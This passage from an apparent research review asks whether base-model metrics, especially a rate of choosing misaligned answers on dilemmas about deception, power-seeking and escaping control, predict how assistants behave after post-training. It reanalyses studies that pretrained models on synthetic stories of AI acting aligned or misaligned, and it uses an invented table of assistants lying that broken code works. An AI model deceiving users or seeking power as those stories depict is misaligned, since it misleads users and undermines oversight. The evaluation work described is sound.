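For ovarian cancer, the individual-level figure was 0.89 and the trial-level figure about 0.94, and the researchers concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival. A study of macular degeneration, an eye disease, tested whether the change in eyesight after six months could stand in for the change after twelve. The figures were only 0.48 and 0.69, too low for a reliable surrogate, even though both measurements used the same test on the same patients. Similarly, giving the base model and the assistant the same questions does not guarantee a good prediction.

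A stand-in measure can predict how individual patients fare without predicting how well a treatment works. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Some of them have no tumour left in the tissue removed at surgery, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of recurrence and other events of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on later events (a trial-level R² of 0.03).

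They give three explanations, each of which could apply to base models. A treatment may affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Some other factor, such as the stage of the disease, may influence both the surrogate and survival, making them correlate across patients. And doctors may act on the surrogate, giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours did not disappear. This can erase the trial-level association even when the surrogate is perfect. Developers may similarly add safety examples in post-training when a base model scores badly on a metric. This would change the outcome, so the metric would seem not to predict it.

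### What regulators accept

Regulators sometimes accept a stand-in measure without trial-level evidence. According to the same paper, as of 2022 the FDA accepted complete response in this setting as grounds for accelerated approval, judging it reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit. Full approval still required evidence on long-term outcomes. The paper calls this position ambiguous, because no one had shown trial-level surrogacy, but clinically tenable.

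In trials of treatment after surgery, survival without recurrence predicted overall survival well for colon cancer, stomach cancer, melanoma and one type of breast cancer (trial-level R² was 0.85 for the breast cancer trials). In advanced disease, tumour shrinkage and survival without progression failed to predict overall survival for most of the solid tumours assessed with individual patient data. The successful measures used events close to the final outcome, such as the return of the cancer, whereas a base model's answers to multiple-choice questions are much further from an assistant's conduct.

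A developer could adopt the FDA's two stages by using a plausible metric to choose provisionally between datasets, then testing the assistants before relying on that choice.

### The smallest change that predicts a benefit

A doctor cannot tell from an R² of 0.7 whether a particular improvement in the surrogate is large enough to matter. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) therefore proposed reporting the smallest effect on the surrogate, in its own units, that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome.

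To find it, researchers plot each trial's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate, fit a line and draw 95% prediction limits around it. If positive numbers mean benefit, the threshold is the point at which the lower limit crosses zero:

predicted β − 1.96 × (standard error of the prediction) = 0

Below the threshold, the treatment could plausibly have no effect on the outcome. The factor of 1.96 applies when there are many trials and has to be larger when there are few.

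Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, applied the method to 20 trials. In early disease, the threshold for recurrence or death was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a treatment had to cut that risk by at least 7% to predict longer survival. In advanced disease, the threshold for progression or death was 0.86, but it depended heavily on one 150-patient trial in which the benefits were unusually large. Without that trial, the threshold was 0.77, and the correlation between treatment effects on progression or death and on survival fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

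Researchers calculate these thresholds as if they knew the new treatment's effect on the surrogate exactly. In practice they have only an estimate, so its whole confidence interval should lie beyond the threshold. If the threshold for a base-model metric were a drop of 8 points, an estimated drop of 10 points with an interval from 5 to 15 would not be enough.

A threshold is more useful to developers than a correlation because, when choosing data, they need to know how far a metric must move before they can predict a change in behaviour. A threshold can also show that a metric has no practical use. If the misaligned-letter rate has to fall by 40 points before anyone can predict less lying, and no realistic data change lowers it by more than 15, the developer has to test the assistants anyway.

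### The surrogate paradox

In the arrhythmia trial, the drugs improved the surrogate, and better surrogate values were associated with longer life, but the drugs still killed people. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions then in use. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that knowing the surrogate has a causal effect on the outcome does not rule out the paradox either.

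*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox, for measurements on which higher is better. A higher surrogate value must always go with a better chance of a good outcome. The treatment must raise the chance of exceeding every surrogate value, or at least not lower it. And at any given surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones:

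P(T > t | S = s, Z = 1) ≥ P(T > t | S = s, Z = 0)

This last condition is weaker than Prentice's fourth criterion because it allows the treatment to have extra benefits outside the surrogate, but not extra harms. If the first two conditions held for the arrhythmia drugs, as doctors believed, the third must have failed.

Researchers can't check these conditions without outcome data, but they can ask in advance whether a violation is likely. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele. Here they are with examples for base models:

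- *Might the treatment harm the outcome directly?* Removing every text about deception could lower the misaligned-letter rate but leave the assistant worse at recognising when an answer is misleading.
- *Might something else explain the association between surrogate and outcome?* Larger models may do better on both the metric and the outcome because they understand the questions better.
- *Might the treatment change the surrogate in different cases from those where the surrogate matters?* Removing stories about rogue AI might change the answers to dilemmas about shutdown, while the metric predicts lying about code only through its dilemmas about admitting mistakes.

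The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues resembles the paradox in reverse. A developer who judged the data by the base model's toxicity would have rejected it, even though it helped the steered models.

### A matched pair as a trial

To use the trial-level method, a developer needs pairs of base models that differ only in one deliberate change to their training data. Both models in a pair go through the same post-training recipe. The difference between the base models' metric scores is the effect on the surrogate, and the difference between the resulting assistants' behaviour is the effect on the outcome. Each pair gives one point on the plot, as one trial does in medicine. The developer then checks whether changes in the metric predict changes in the outcome across many pairs.

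An invented example shows how different this can be from a correlation across models. Four developers each train two base models, one standard and one with altered training data. The metric is the misaligned-letter rate, and the outcome is how often the assistant tells users that broken code works. Lower is better for both.

| Developer | Metric, standard → altered | Lying, standard → altered | Effect on metric | Effect on lying |
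|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% → 60% | 40% → 39% | −10 points | −1 point |
| B | 55% → 47% | 30% → 32% | −8 points | +2 points |
| C | 36% → 32% | 20% → 22% | −4 points | +2 points |
| D | 20% → 18% | 10% → 9% | −2 points | −1 point |

Across the eight models, the metric's correlation with lying is 0.97 and its rank correlation is 0.95, but across the four pairs, the correlation between the change in the metric and the change in lying is exactly zero. A line through the eight points implies that lowering the metric by 10 points will reduce lying by about 6. When developer A lowered it by 10 points, lying fell by 1, and when developers B and C lowered it, lying rose.

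The strong correlation comes from differences between the developers. Developer D may have had low rates of both because it used cleaner data throughout, or a larger model. The metric would help someone choose between D's models and A's, but it doesn't help developer B decide whether to keep the altered data.

### Trial-level tests of AI evaluations

Companies that build products on language models must similarly decide whether an offline test can replace an experiment on users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to this problem. The treatment is a change to the product, such as a new prompt. The surrogate is a score on a set of test tasks, and the outcome comes from an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

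Schultzberg proves that the two levels are independent. Prentice's conditions can hold perfectly within every experiment even when the effect on the test score does not predict the effect on users. The reverse is also possible. Other results in the paper are relevant to base models, although it considers outcomes like customer satisfaction rather than safety.

Pooling different kinds of change can create a relation between two measures that is absent within each kind. In one constructed example, the trial-level R² is 0 within each of two classes of change but 0.81 when they are combined, because one class has better average effects on both measures. A study that mixes data filtering with the addition of safety examples could therefore find a strong relation that doesn't hold within either class. Schultzberg advises defining the classes before looking at the results, and calls validation across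 different models the extreme case of the same error.

Random error has the opposite effect and hides relations that exist. The R² that an analyst observes tends towards the true R² multiplied by the reliability of each set of effects, where reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences:

observed R² = reliability of metric effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²

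If two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, random error shrinks a true R² of 0.6 to 0.24. A weak result from a few noisy pairs of base models is therefore poor evidence that the metric has failed. Analysts can correct for this shrinkage if they know how large the random errors are.

A biased judge model does more damage than a noisy one. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good answers from the old version of a product but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because of the new version's style. In Schultzberg's example, this turns a real improvement of 2 percentage points into an apparent decline of 0.25 points. Adding test questions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Data changes can easily alter a model's style, so a validation should have people label answers from both models in a pair and check that the judge is equally accurate on each.

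Few decisions can be based on a surrogate alone, even a fairly good one. In a simulated case with a true R² of 0.6, a company that accepted a 10% risk of harming users could use the test score alone to adopt 14% of changes and reject 6%. It would need an A/B test for the other 80%.

The paper also tries the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. The effects on clarity ratings and clicks were both measured precisely, but that could not make up for the weak relationship between them (R² = 0.023). The rule would have allowed a headline to be adopted without testing only if its rating improved by at least 134 points on a 100-point scale.

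*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes evaluating medical models in stages, like the phases of a drug trial. It separates assumptions about the test task from assumptions about the real-world outcome, because a better benchmark can fix only those about the task.

### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference is the number of trials. Buyse and colleagues found four ovarian cancer trials too few for their method, so they treated hospitals within the larger trials as separate units, which gave them 50. In their simulations with small differences between trials, they could fit the full statistical model in 98% of runs with 50 trials but only 44% with ten. Schultzberg simulated collections of 100 past changes and found that one in five collections produced a rule that exceeded its intended error rate. Sam and colleagues tested four start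 times, which give three comparisons against the same baseline.

A threshold based on so few points is almost meaningless. A line fitted to four pairs leaves two degrees of freedom, so the 95% prediction limits lie at least 4.3 residual standard deviations from the line, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Splitting the outcome by topic gives more points, as splitting a trial by hospital does. But every topic would reuse the same two models, whereas each hospital has its own patients.

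Tests on base models also lack an equivalent of a drug trial's hundreds of randomised patients. Random assignment spreads differences between patients over both groups, and large groups average them out. A matched pair has only one model on each side. If the two models start from different random weights or see their data in a different order, part of the difference between them is due to chance, and testing them on more questions will not remove it. Training each version several times would help, but this is usually affordable only for small models.

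In other respects the developer is better placed than the doctor. A doctor can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point, but a developer can copy a base model and post-train each copy with a different recipe. The developer also controls exactly what differs between the two models in a pair.

Post-training recipes change every few months, and a relation that held under an old recipe may not hold under a new one. In advanced colorectal cancer, a similar change weakened delayed progression as a surrogate for survival. Buyse, Saad and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.98 from ten trials run when patients had few options after their cancer progressed. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. One likely reason is that patients by then had more effective drugs available after progression, which changed how long they lived but not when their cancer had progressed.

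A developer who relies on a metric may not notice such a change, because nobody post-trains the base models that score worse on it. For products, Schultzberg's remedy is to run the full experiment on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise be decided by the score alone. For base models, this means occasionally post-training both models in a pair with the current recipe, even when one scores clearly better. The developer should choose these pairs at random, because someone who picks only the surprising ones will misjudge how often the metric is wrong.

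## Scoring how well a metric ranks base models

A trial-level analysis needs many matched pairs of base models, and few teams can afford to train them. A simpler test is to give several base models the same post-training, then compare their ranking on the metric with their ranking on the outcome. The score depends on which models are chosen as well as on the metric.

### Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

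Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, state the goal formally. They want a score S, calculated from the base model alone, such that a base model with a higher score always does better after post-training. For any two base models θᵢ and θⱼ:

S(θᵢ) > S(θⱼ) ⟹ outcome(θᵢ) > outcome(θⱼ)

A real metric will fail for some pairs, so researchers need a measure of how nearly it succeeds. Spearman's rank correlation compares each model's position in the two orderings. If there are n models, and d is the difference between a model's rank on the metric and its rank on the outcome, then:

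ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. This formula assumes no two models tie. If some do, analysts give the tied models the average of the ranks they occupy, then calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

Kendall's rank correlation compares models two at a time. A pair is concordant if the metric and the outcome put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs:

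τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Pairwise accuracy uses the same counts:

accuracy = C / (C + D)

Without ties, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a τ of 0, and an accuracy of 60% gives a τ of only 0.2.

These measures can rank two metrics differently. Suppose a metric ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E. It gets two of the ten pairs wrong if the true order is B, A, D, C, E, and also if the true order is C, A, B, D, E. Pairwise accuracy is 80% in both cases, and τ is 0.6. But ρ is 0.8 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, because squaring the rank differences gives extra weight to C being misplaced by two positions.

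Pairwise accuracy suits a developer choosing between two datasets, since it estimates the chance of choosing correctly, provided the two resemble a typical pair in the study. Kendall's τ contains the same information and has a standard version for ties, tau-b. Ties are common when the outcome is rare and several assistants score zero. Spearman's ρ suits a developer who plans to work down a ranked list, post-training the most promising candidates, because one badly misplaced model could then matter a lot.

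None of these measures accounts for how much the models differ on the outcome. In pairwise accuracy, ranking two assistants in the wrong order counts the same whether they misbehave 9.3% and 9.4% of the time or 9% and 43%. A validation should therefore also report how much worse the model the metric ranked first turned out than the best model available.

A metric can easily rank very few models perfectly by chance. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) applied the same light SFT, on 70,000 examples, to four base models and tested them on 500 software-repair tasks. It reports a ρ of 1 between the base-model scores and the later ones, which it sensibly presents as a consistency check, not as proof that the base-model score predicts post-trained performance. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that three different base-model measurements all put three models in the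 same order as their coding scores after identical SFT. A random ordering would match the true one 1 time in 24 for four models and 1 time in 6 for three. The agreement between the three measurements adds little evidence, because they all rank the same three models.

### A matched suite with different text about AI

The suite from Tice and colleagues is large enough for a more informative test, and it concerns safety. All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They differ in the AI-related text they were trained on. For the "filtered" models, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents.

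Other models were trained on extra synthetic documents. The researchers took 2,671 of their test questions, all derived from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each question, they had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned action. The documents imitate news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each model was trained on only one of the two kinds. Some models trained on them throughout, where they made up about 1% of the tokens, some only during midtraining, and some only in an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens.

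The resulting eleven base models all went through the same SFT and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The SFT data consisted of 2.15 million conversations from the Olmo 3 mix plus multiple-choice questions in chat form. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the test questions concern deception, power-seeking and escape from control.

The metric is the base model's misaligned-letter rate. The outcome is the same rate after post-training, when the prompt describes the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. On the questions derived from articles, the unfiltered model's rate was 45% before post-training and 34% after. The model given alignment documents throughout training had a rate of 9% at both stages. Both models had the same post-training, so Tice and colleagues conclude that the effect of the pretraining data persisted.

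### The ranking of the eleven models

Tice and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, so all the ranks and scores in this example were calculated for this report from their published rates. Rank 1 is the lowest rate of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Base model | Assistant | Rank before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, alignment documents in final stage | 0.9% | 9.4% | 1 → 3 |
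| Filtered, alignment documents in midtraining | 2.3% | 12.6% | 2 → 5 |
| Filtered, alignment documents in final stage | 2.8% | 12.4% | 3 → 4 |
| Filtered, alignment documents throughout | 4.2% | 7.3% | 4 → 1 |
| Unfiltered, alignment documents in midtraining | 6.0% | 13.8% | 5 → 6 |
| Unfiltered, alignment documents throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 6 → 2 |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 7 → 8 |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 8 → 9 |
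| Unfiltered, misalignment documents throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 9 → 7 |
| Unfiltered, misalignment documents in midtraining | 67.2% | 42.3% | 10 → 10 |
| Unfiltered, misalignment documents in final stage | 73.5% | 42.6% | 11 → 11 |

The squared rank differences add up to 46, so:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 46) / (11 × 120) = 0.79

The metric gets 45 of the 55 pairs right, an accuracy of 82% and a τ of 0.64. This looks like good evidence for the metric until the pairs are split according to whether the models read alignment documents:

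| Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model with alignment documents, one without | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| Both without alignment documents | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Both with alignment documents | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| All pairs | 45 of 55 | 82% |

Among the six models trained on alignment documents, the metric predicts the ranking after post-training no better than guessing. Their squared rank differences add up to 40, which gives a ρ of 1 − 240/210, or −0.14. The strong overall correlation comes mostly from the difference between these six models and the other five. Much of the mismatch within the six depends on when they were trained on the documents, since the two that had them throughout training ranked fourth and sixth before post-training but first and second after it.

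Developers rarely need a metric to make the easy comparison. Someone who already knows that alignment documents help will be choosing between several versions of them, and the eleven models give no evidence that the metric can guide that choice. They don't rule it out either, because six models are too few for a precise estimate and some of the assistants' rates are too close together to order reliably.

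How much a developer gains by following the metric depends on the candidates in the same way. The top-ranked model is the unfiltered one with alignment documents in the final stage, whose assistant gave misaligned answers 9.4% of the time. This was a reasonable choice, since the best assistant's rate was 7.3%. Picking at random from all eleven models would give an expected rate of 21.1%, so using the metric would lower the rate by nearly 12 percentage points. Picking at random from the six models with alignment documents would give an expected rate of 10.8%, so the metric would lower it by only 1.4 points.

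The wording of the system prompt makes little difference to these conclusions. Tice and colleagues tested the eleven assistants under four system prompts, and the assistants ranked in the same order under three of them. Under the fourth, which gave only instructions for answering and didn't describe the assistant, ρ is 0.82, and the metric correctly orders 8 of the 15 pairs of models with alignment documents.

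Post-training also brought the models closer together. The base models' rates of misaligned answers ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, and the assistants' from 7.3% to 42.6%. The rate rose for all six models trained on alignment documents and fell for the other five. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch between the post-training safety data, which dealt mainly with misuse, and the risks in their questions. A base-model rate of 0.9% would poorly predict the assistant's rate.

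Pearson correlation, which uses the rates themselves instead of their ranks, makes the metric look even better. It is 0.94 for the eleven models because the two groups are far apart on both measures. The same caution applies to other studies that report Pearson correlation. Li, Ma and colleagues tested whether base models can tell a response that meets every item on a checklist from one that breaks some of them. Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of up to 0.91 with the scores of the corresponding assistants. But the models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and a high correlation across such different models does not necessarily help anyone choose between two similar ones. The measurement also favoured a newer model with 4 billion parameters over an older one with 7 billion, and the smaller model did perform better after reinforcement learning. This result is more encouraging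 because the comparison is harder, but it covers only one pair of models.

### A data change with opposite effects before and after post-training

The model whose training included misalignment documents throughout gave more misaligned answers than the unfiltered model before post-training (51% against 45%) but fewer after it (21% against 34%). If the two models are treated as a matched pair, the change in data worsened the metric by 6 percentage points and improved the outcome by 13, so a developer who used the metric to choose between them would have picked the one that gave more misaligned answers after post-training.

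The model with misalignment documents also became the better assistant under the other three system prompts. On 1,503 further questions derived from a textbook, both base models had a rate of 40%, but the assistants' rates were 15% with misalignment documents and 31% without.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as in the 4chan experiment, where training on toxic text made it easier to steer a model away from toxicity. This is consistent with the result that models trained on misalignment documents late in training were still the worst after post-training. A model trained on text about misaligned AI for most of its training may represent such behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for SFT and DPO to target.

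This explanation is uncertain for three reasons. The same model's rate of misaligned answers had already fallen sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misalignment documents in its data stayed the same, and the researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up to explain this. The unfiltered model also had the strongest bias towards one answer position, both before and after post-training. That bias pulls its rate towards 50%, so it may have made the unfiltered assistant look worse than it was. Finally, each model took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers did only one training run for each version of the data.

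### Separating the metric's questions from the outcome's

The metric and the outcome for the eleven models use the same questions, which can inflate the correlation. The textbook questions provide a check on this, because the researchers wrote no synthetic documents for them.

Ranking the base models on the article questions and the assistants on the textbook questions gives a ρ of 0.80, and the metric orders 46 of 55 pairs correctly. Among the six models with alignment documents, it orders 8 of 15 correctly. These figures are almost the same as before, so the overall correlation is not explained by using the same questions for both rankings, and the choice of questions did not cause the metric's failure among the six.

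However, both sets of questions have the same two-option format, and the multiple-choice practice in midtraining and SFT may have helped the models keep their answers from one stage to the next. The evidence therefore covers whether a model's answers to such dilemmas persist, not how it behaves in conversations or when using tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not capable enough for more realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

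One test covered a different subject, using personality questions with four options each. Before post-training, the alignment documents lowered the models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models. An effect of pretraining data can evidently survive post-training on one kind of question and largely disappear on another, even when both are multiple choice.

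### Fifty variants of one model

Research on capabilities offers a better template for the size and design of a validation. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) created 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its training on 100 billion tokens. They varied the mix of data sources, the filtering and labelling of documents, and the training objective. Some variants were trained to predict the next word as usual, some to fill in gaps in a passage, and some to do both.

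The researchers then fine-tuned the variants on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. Fifty models form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether a measurement on the base models correctly predicted which model would do better after fine-tuning.

Some of the measurements were perplexities, which show how poorly a model predicts text, so that lower is better. Others were few-shot scores, for which the researchers put one or five solved examples in the prompt and tested the base model on the task. The table gives pairwise accuracy for each group of fine-tuning tasks:

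| Measurement on the base model | Commonsense | Retrieved documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Gap-filling perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Ordinary perplexity, a standard way to monitor pretraining, was worse than guessing at predicting which of two same-size models would perform better after fine-tuning. Choosing the model with *higher* perplexity would have been right in 62% to 67% of pairs, but a developer who discovers this after seeing the results needs to confirm it on new models before relying on it. Perplexity probably failed because training a model to fill gaps makes it worse at next-word prediction but better prepared for fine-tuning. Perplexity does track performance well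 across models of different sizes, so a metric can work across sizes and still fail among models of the same size.

The few-shot results are also a reason not to choose a metric by how closely it resembles the outcome. The few-shot score for answering from memory correctly predicted fine-tuned performance on those same tasks less than half the time. The score with retrieved documents was the best few-shot predictor for all three groups. Matching the metric's subject to the outcome's helped greatly in the word-embedding studies, but it didn't reliably help here.

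Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine all five measurements. In each of 20 runs, they trained it on pairs from a random 60% of the variants and tested it on pairs from the other 40%. Splitting by variant is essential because each variant appears in 49 pairs, so a random split of the pairs would have tested the classifier on variants it had already learned about. The classifier was right in 73% to 75% of pairs, depending on the tasks, which is a useful improvement over most single measurements. It did almost as well when they trained it on one group of tasks and tested it on another.

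Accuracy depended on how much the two models differed in performance after fine-tuning. The researchers sorted the pairs into five equal groups by the size of this gap. For the smallest gaps, the classifier and the best few-shot score were correct about half the time, no better than guessing. For the largest gaps, they were correct about 90% of the time. Ordinary perplexity became less accurate as the gap grew, which confirms that its errors were not just noise.

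A validation can therefore get a high pairwise accuracy by including some very good and some very bad models, as happened with the eleven models above. A report that gives accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps lets developers look up the kind of comparison they face. It should also give accuracy separately for each kind of change between models. When Zeng and colleagues compared variants trained only to fill gaps in text with variants trained on both objectives, one measurement was right in only about 20% of pairs on commonsense tasks, but in at least 60% on the other two groups of tasks.

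An imperfect metric can still save money by ruling out some models before post-training. When the researchers turned the classifier's pairwise predictions into a ranking, the variant that was actually best was always among the top seven or eight, so a developer could post-train only those. For safety, this would be a more defensible use of a base-model metric than choosing a single model with it, as long as the validation shows how often the best model would have been discarded.

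### Tests whose results survive fine-tuning

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) found in *The Magic Correlations* that base models' test results vary greatly in how well they predict results on the same tests after fine-tuning. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures, combining three sources of web text with three proportions of web text and code. They gave all the models SFT on the same collection of instructions, and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after.

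For each benchmark they calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores before and after SFT across the nine mixtures. The average was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones, but individual benchmarks differed widely:

| Benchmark | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
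| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | −0.07 | −0.43 |

On WiC, the mixtures that looked best before SFT tended to look worse after it, at least for the larger models. Fan and colleagues think that instruction training reorganises how models handle subtle questions about language but builds on their existing knowledge of science and everyday situations. They didn't test any safety behaviour, so we can't tell from their results which pattern a misaligned-letter rate would follow. Post-training deliberately changes safety behaviour, which is a reason to expect less stability than on HellaSwag.

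Fan and colleagues describe their results in terms of rankings, but a Pearson correlation does not measure rank. With only three sources of web text, even a correlation of 0.99 could come mainly from large differences between sources, and be little help in choosing among mixtures from the same source. Reporting pairwise accuracy within each source as well as overall would show whether this is the case.

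They also measured confidence, the average probability that a model gave to its chosen answer. The correlation between confidence before and after SFT was 0.66 for the smaller models but only 0.41 for the larger ones, whereas accuracy became more stable with size. This suggests that evaluators who score misalignment questions by preferred letter and by average probability should validate the two methods separately, since one may be more stable through SFT than the other.

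The average over many benchmarks can mislead too. *No Second Run* (2026) applied light SFT to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Between two checkpoints, the average base-model score fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average after SFT rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Developers often have to decide on differences this small. The early checkpoints followed instructions poorly and received two passes of SFT instead of one. *No Second Run* rightly ranked them separately from the later ones, because ranking both groups together would have mixed the effect of the base model with that of the extra SFT.

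A metric validated on small models may not work on large ones. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, switching from lightly filtered web text to text filtered for educational value raised accuracy on sentence-inference tasks by 5.0 points for the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 points for the larger ones. *DataDecide* (2025) studied this problem with models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on each of 25 collections of text. It scored small models by "decision accuracy", or how accurately their results predict which collections give better results at the largest size. The computing power needed for a given decision accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks, and some benchmarks were hard to predict at every size. Eight methods for extrapolating from several small sizes did no better, for the computing power they used, than ranking the collections at a single size.

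*DataDecide* compares base models with larger base models, without post-training. A developer who measures safety on a small base model to predict how a large assistant will behave is relying on two predictions, one from small models to large ones and one from before post-training to after it. A good score for one prediction is not evidence for the other.

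## Using public models when training new ones is too expensive

Evaluators can save money by using the hundreds of language models that developers have already published, instead of training a suite of new ones. Many of these are available as both a base model and an assistant. The models differ in size, data and training methods all at once, so an evaluator has to separate the effects of these differences statistically. Researchers already do this for capabilities with a method called observational scaling, which can be extended to safety.

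### From benchmark scores to a prediction

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The law holds within one family, meaning models that a developer trained in the same way at several sizes, but it may not hold across families because another developer may get better results from the same compute. Most families have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to pool about 100 public models from different families.

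They first collected scores on eight standard benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The main analysis used 77 base models from 21 families.

They then reduced the eight scores to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the variation between models. If Bₘ is the list of scores for model m and γ is the table of weights, the model's capabilities are:

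Sₘ = γBₘ

The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a component for reasoning and one for programming brings the total to about 97%.

Next they checked that these components behave like a measure of scale. Within a family j, each should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

Sₘ ≈ θⱼ log Cₘ + νⱼ

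Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The line fitted the first component well in each family (R² above 0.9). The constants θⱼ and νⱼ differ between families because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently.

The last step predicts the behaviour of interest from the components. If Eₘ is the model's error rate on a new task, then:

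Eₘ ≈ h × σ(β·Sₘ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The weights β show how much each component matters for the task, α shifts the curve sideways, and h sets its maximum, which was 1 in most of the experiments. None of the constants depends on the model family, so the same curve applies to all the models.

### How well the predictions held up

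Ruan and colleagues tested the method by predicting the performance of strong models from that of weak ones. In most tests, they fitted the curve on the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the performance of the other 30. They calculated the components from the 47 alone to keep information about the test models out of the predictor. On four tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden, unpredictable jumps in ability, the components predicted the stronger models' performance much better than training compute or model size did.

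They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts followed the general trend and beat those based on compute, although they were somewhat off for school mathematics with plain prompts.

The results on post-training have limited relevance to safety because they concern gains on a mathematics benchmark, GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues predicted how much two techniques would improve scores. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains eight worked solutions, which lead the model to write out its reasoning. Self-consistency samples five solutions of this kind from the model and takes the most common answer. The researchers fitted separate curves to scores with plain prompts and with each technique, then used the gap between the curves to estimate the benefit for a model of any capability. Curves fitted on weak models predicted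 the scores of stronger ones fairly accurately. They also showed that chain-of-thought prompting helps more as models improve, while self-consistency adds a steadier amount.

Neither technique changes the model's weights. Ruan and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, so their experiments don't show that measurements on a base model predict the effect of SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. In their closest test, they predicted GPT-4's score on agent benchmarks from weaker instruction-tuned models, but they also took the capability scores from the instruction-tuned versions.

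The curve missed the trend on a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the benchmarks covered that skill. Eight capability benchmarks may cover an assistant's willingness to deceive just as poorly, which is a reason to add a safety metric to the predictors.

### What researchers have changed since

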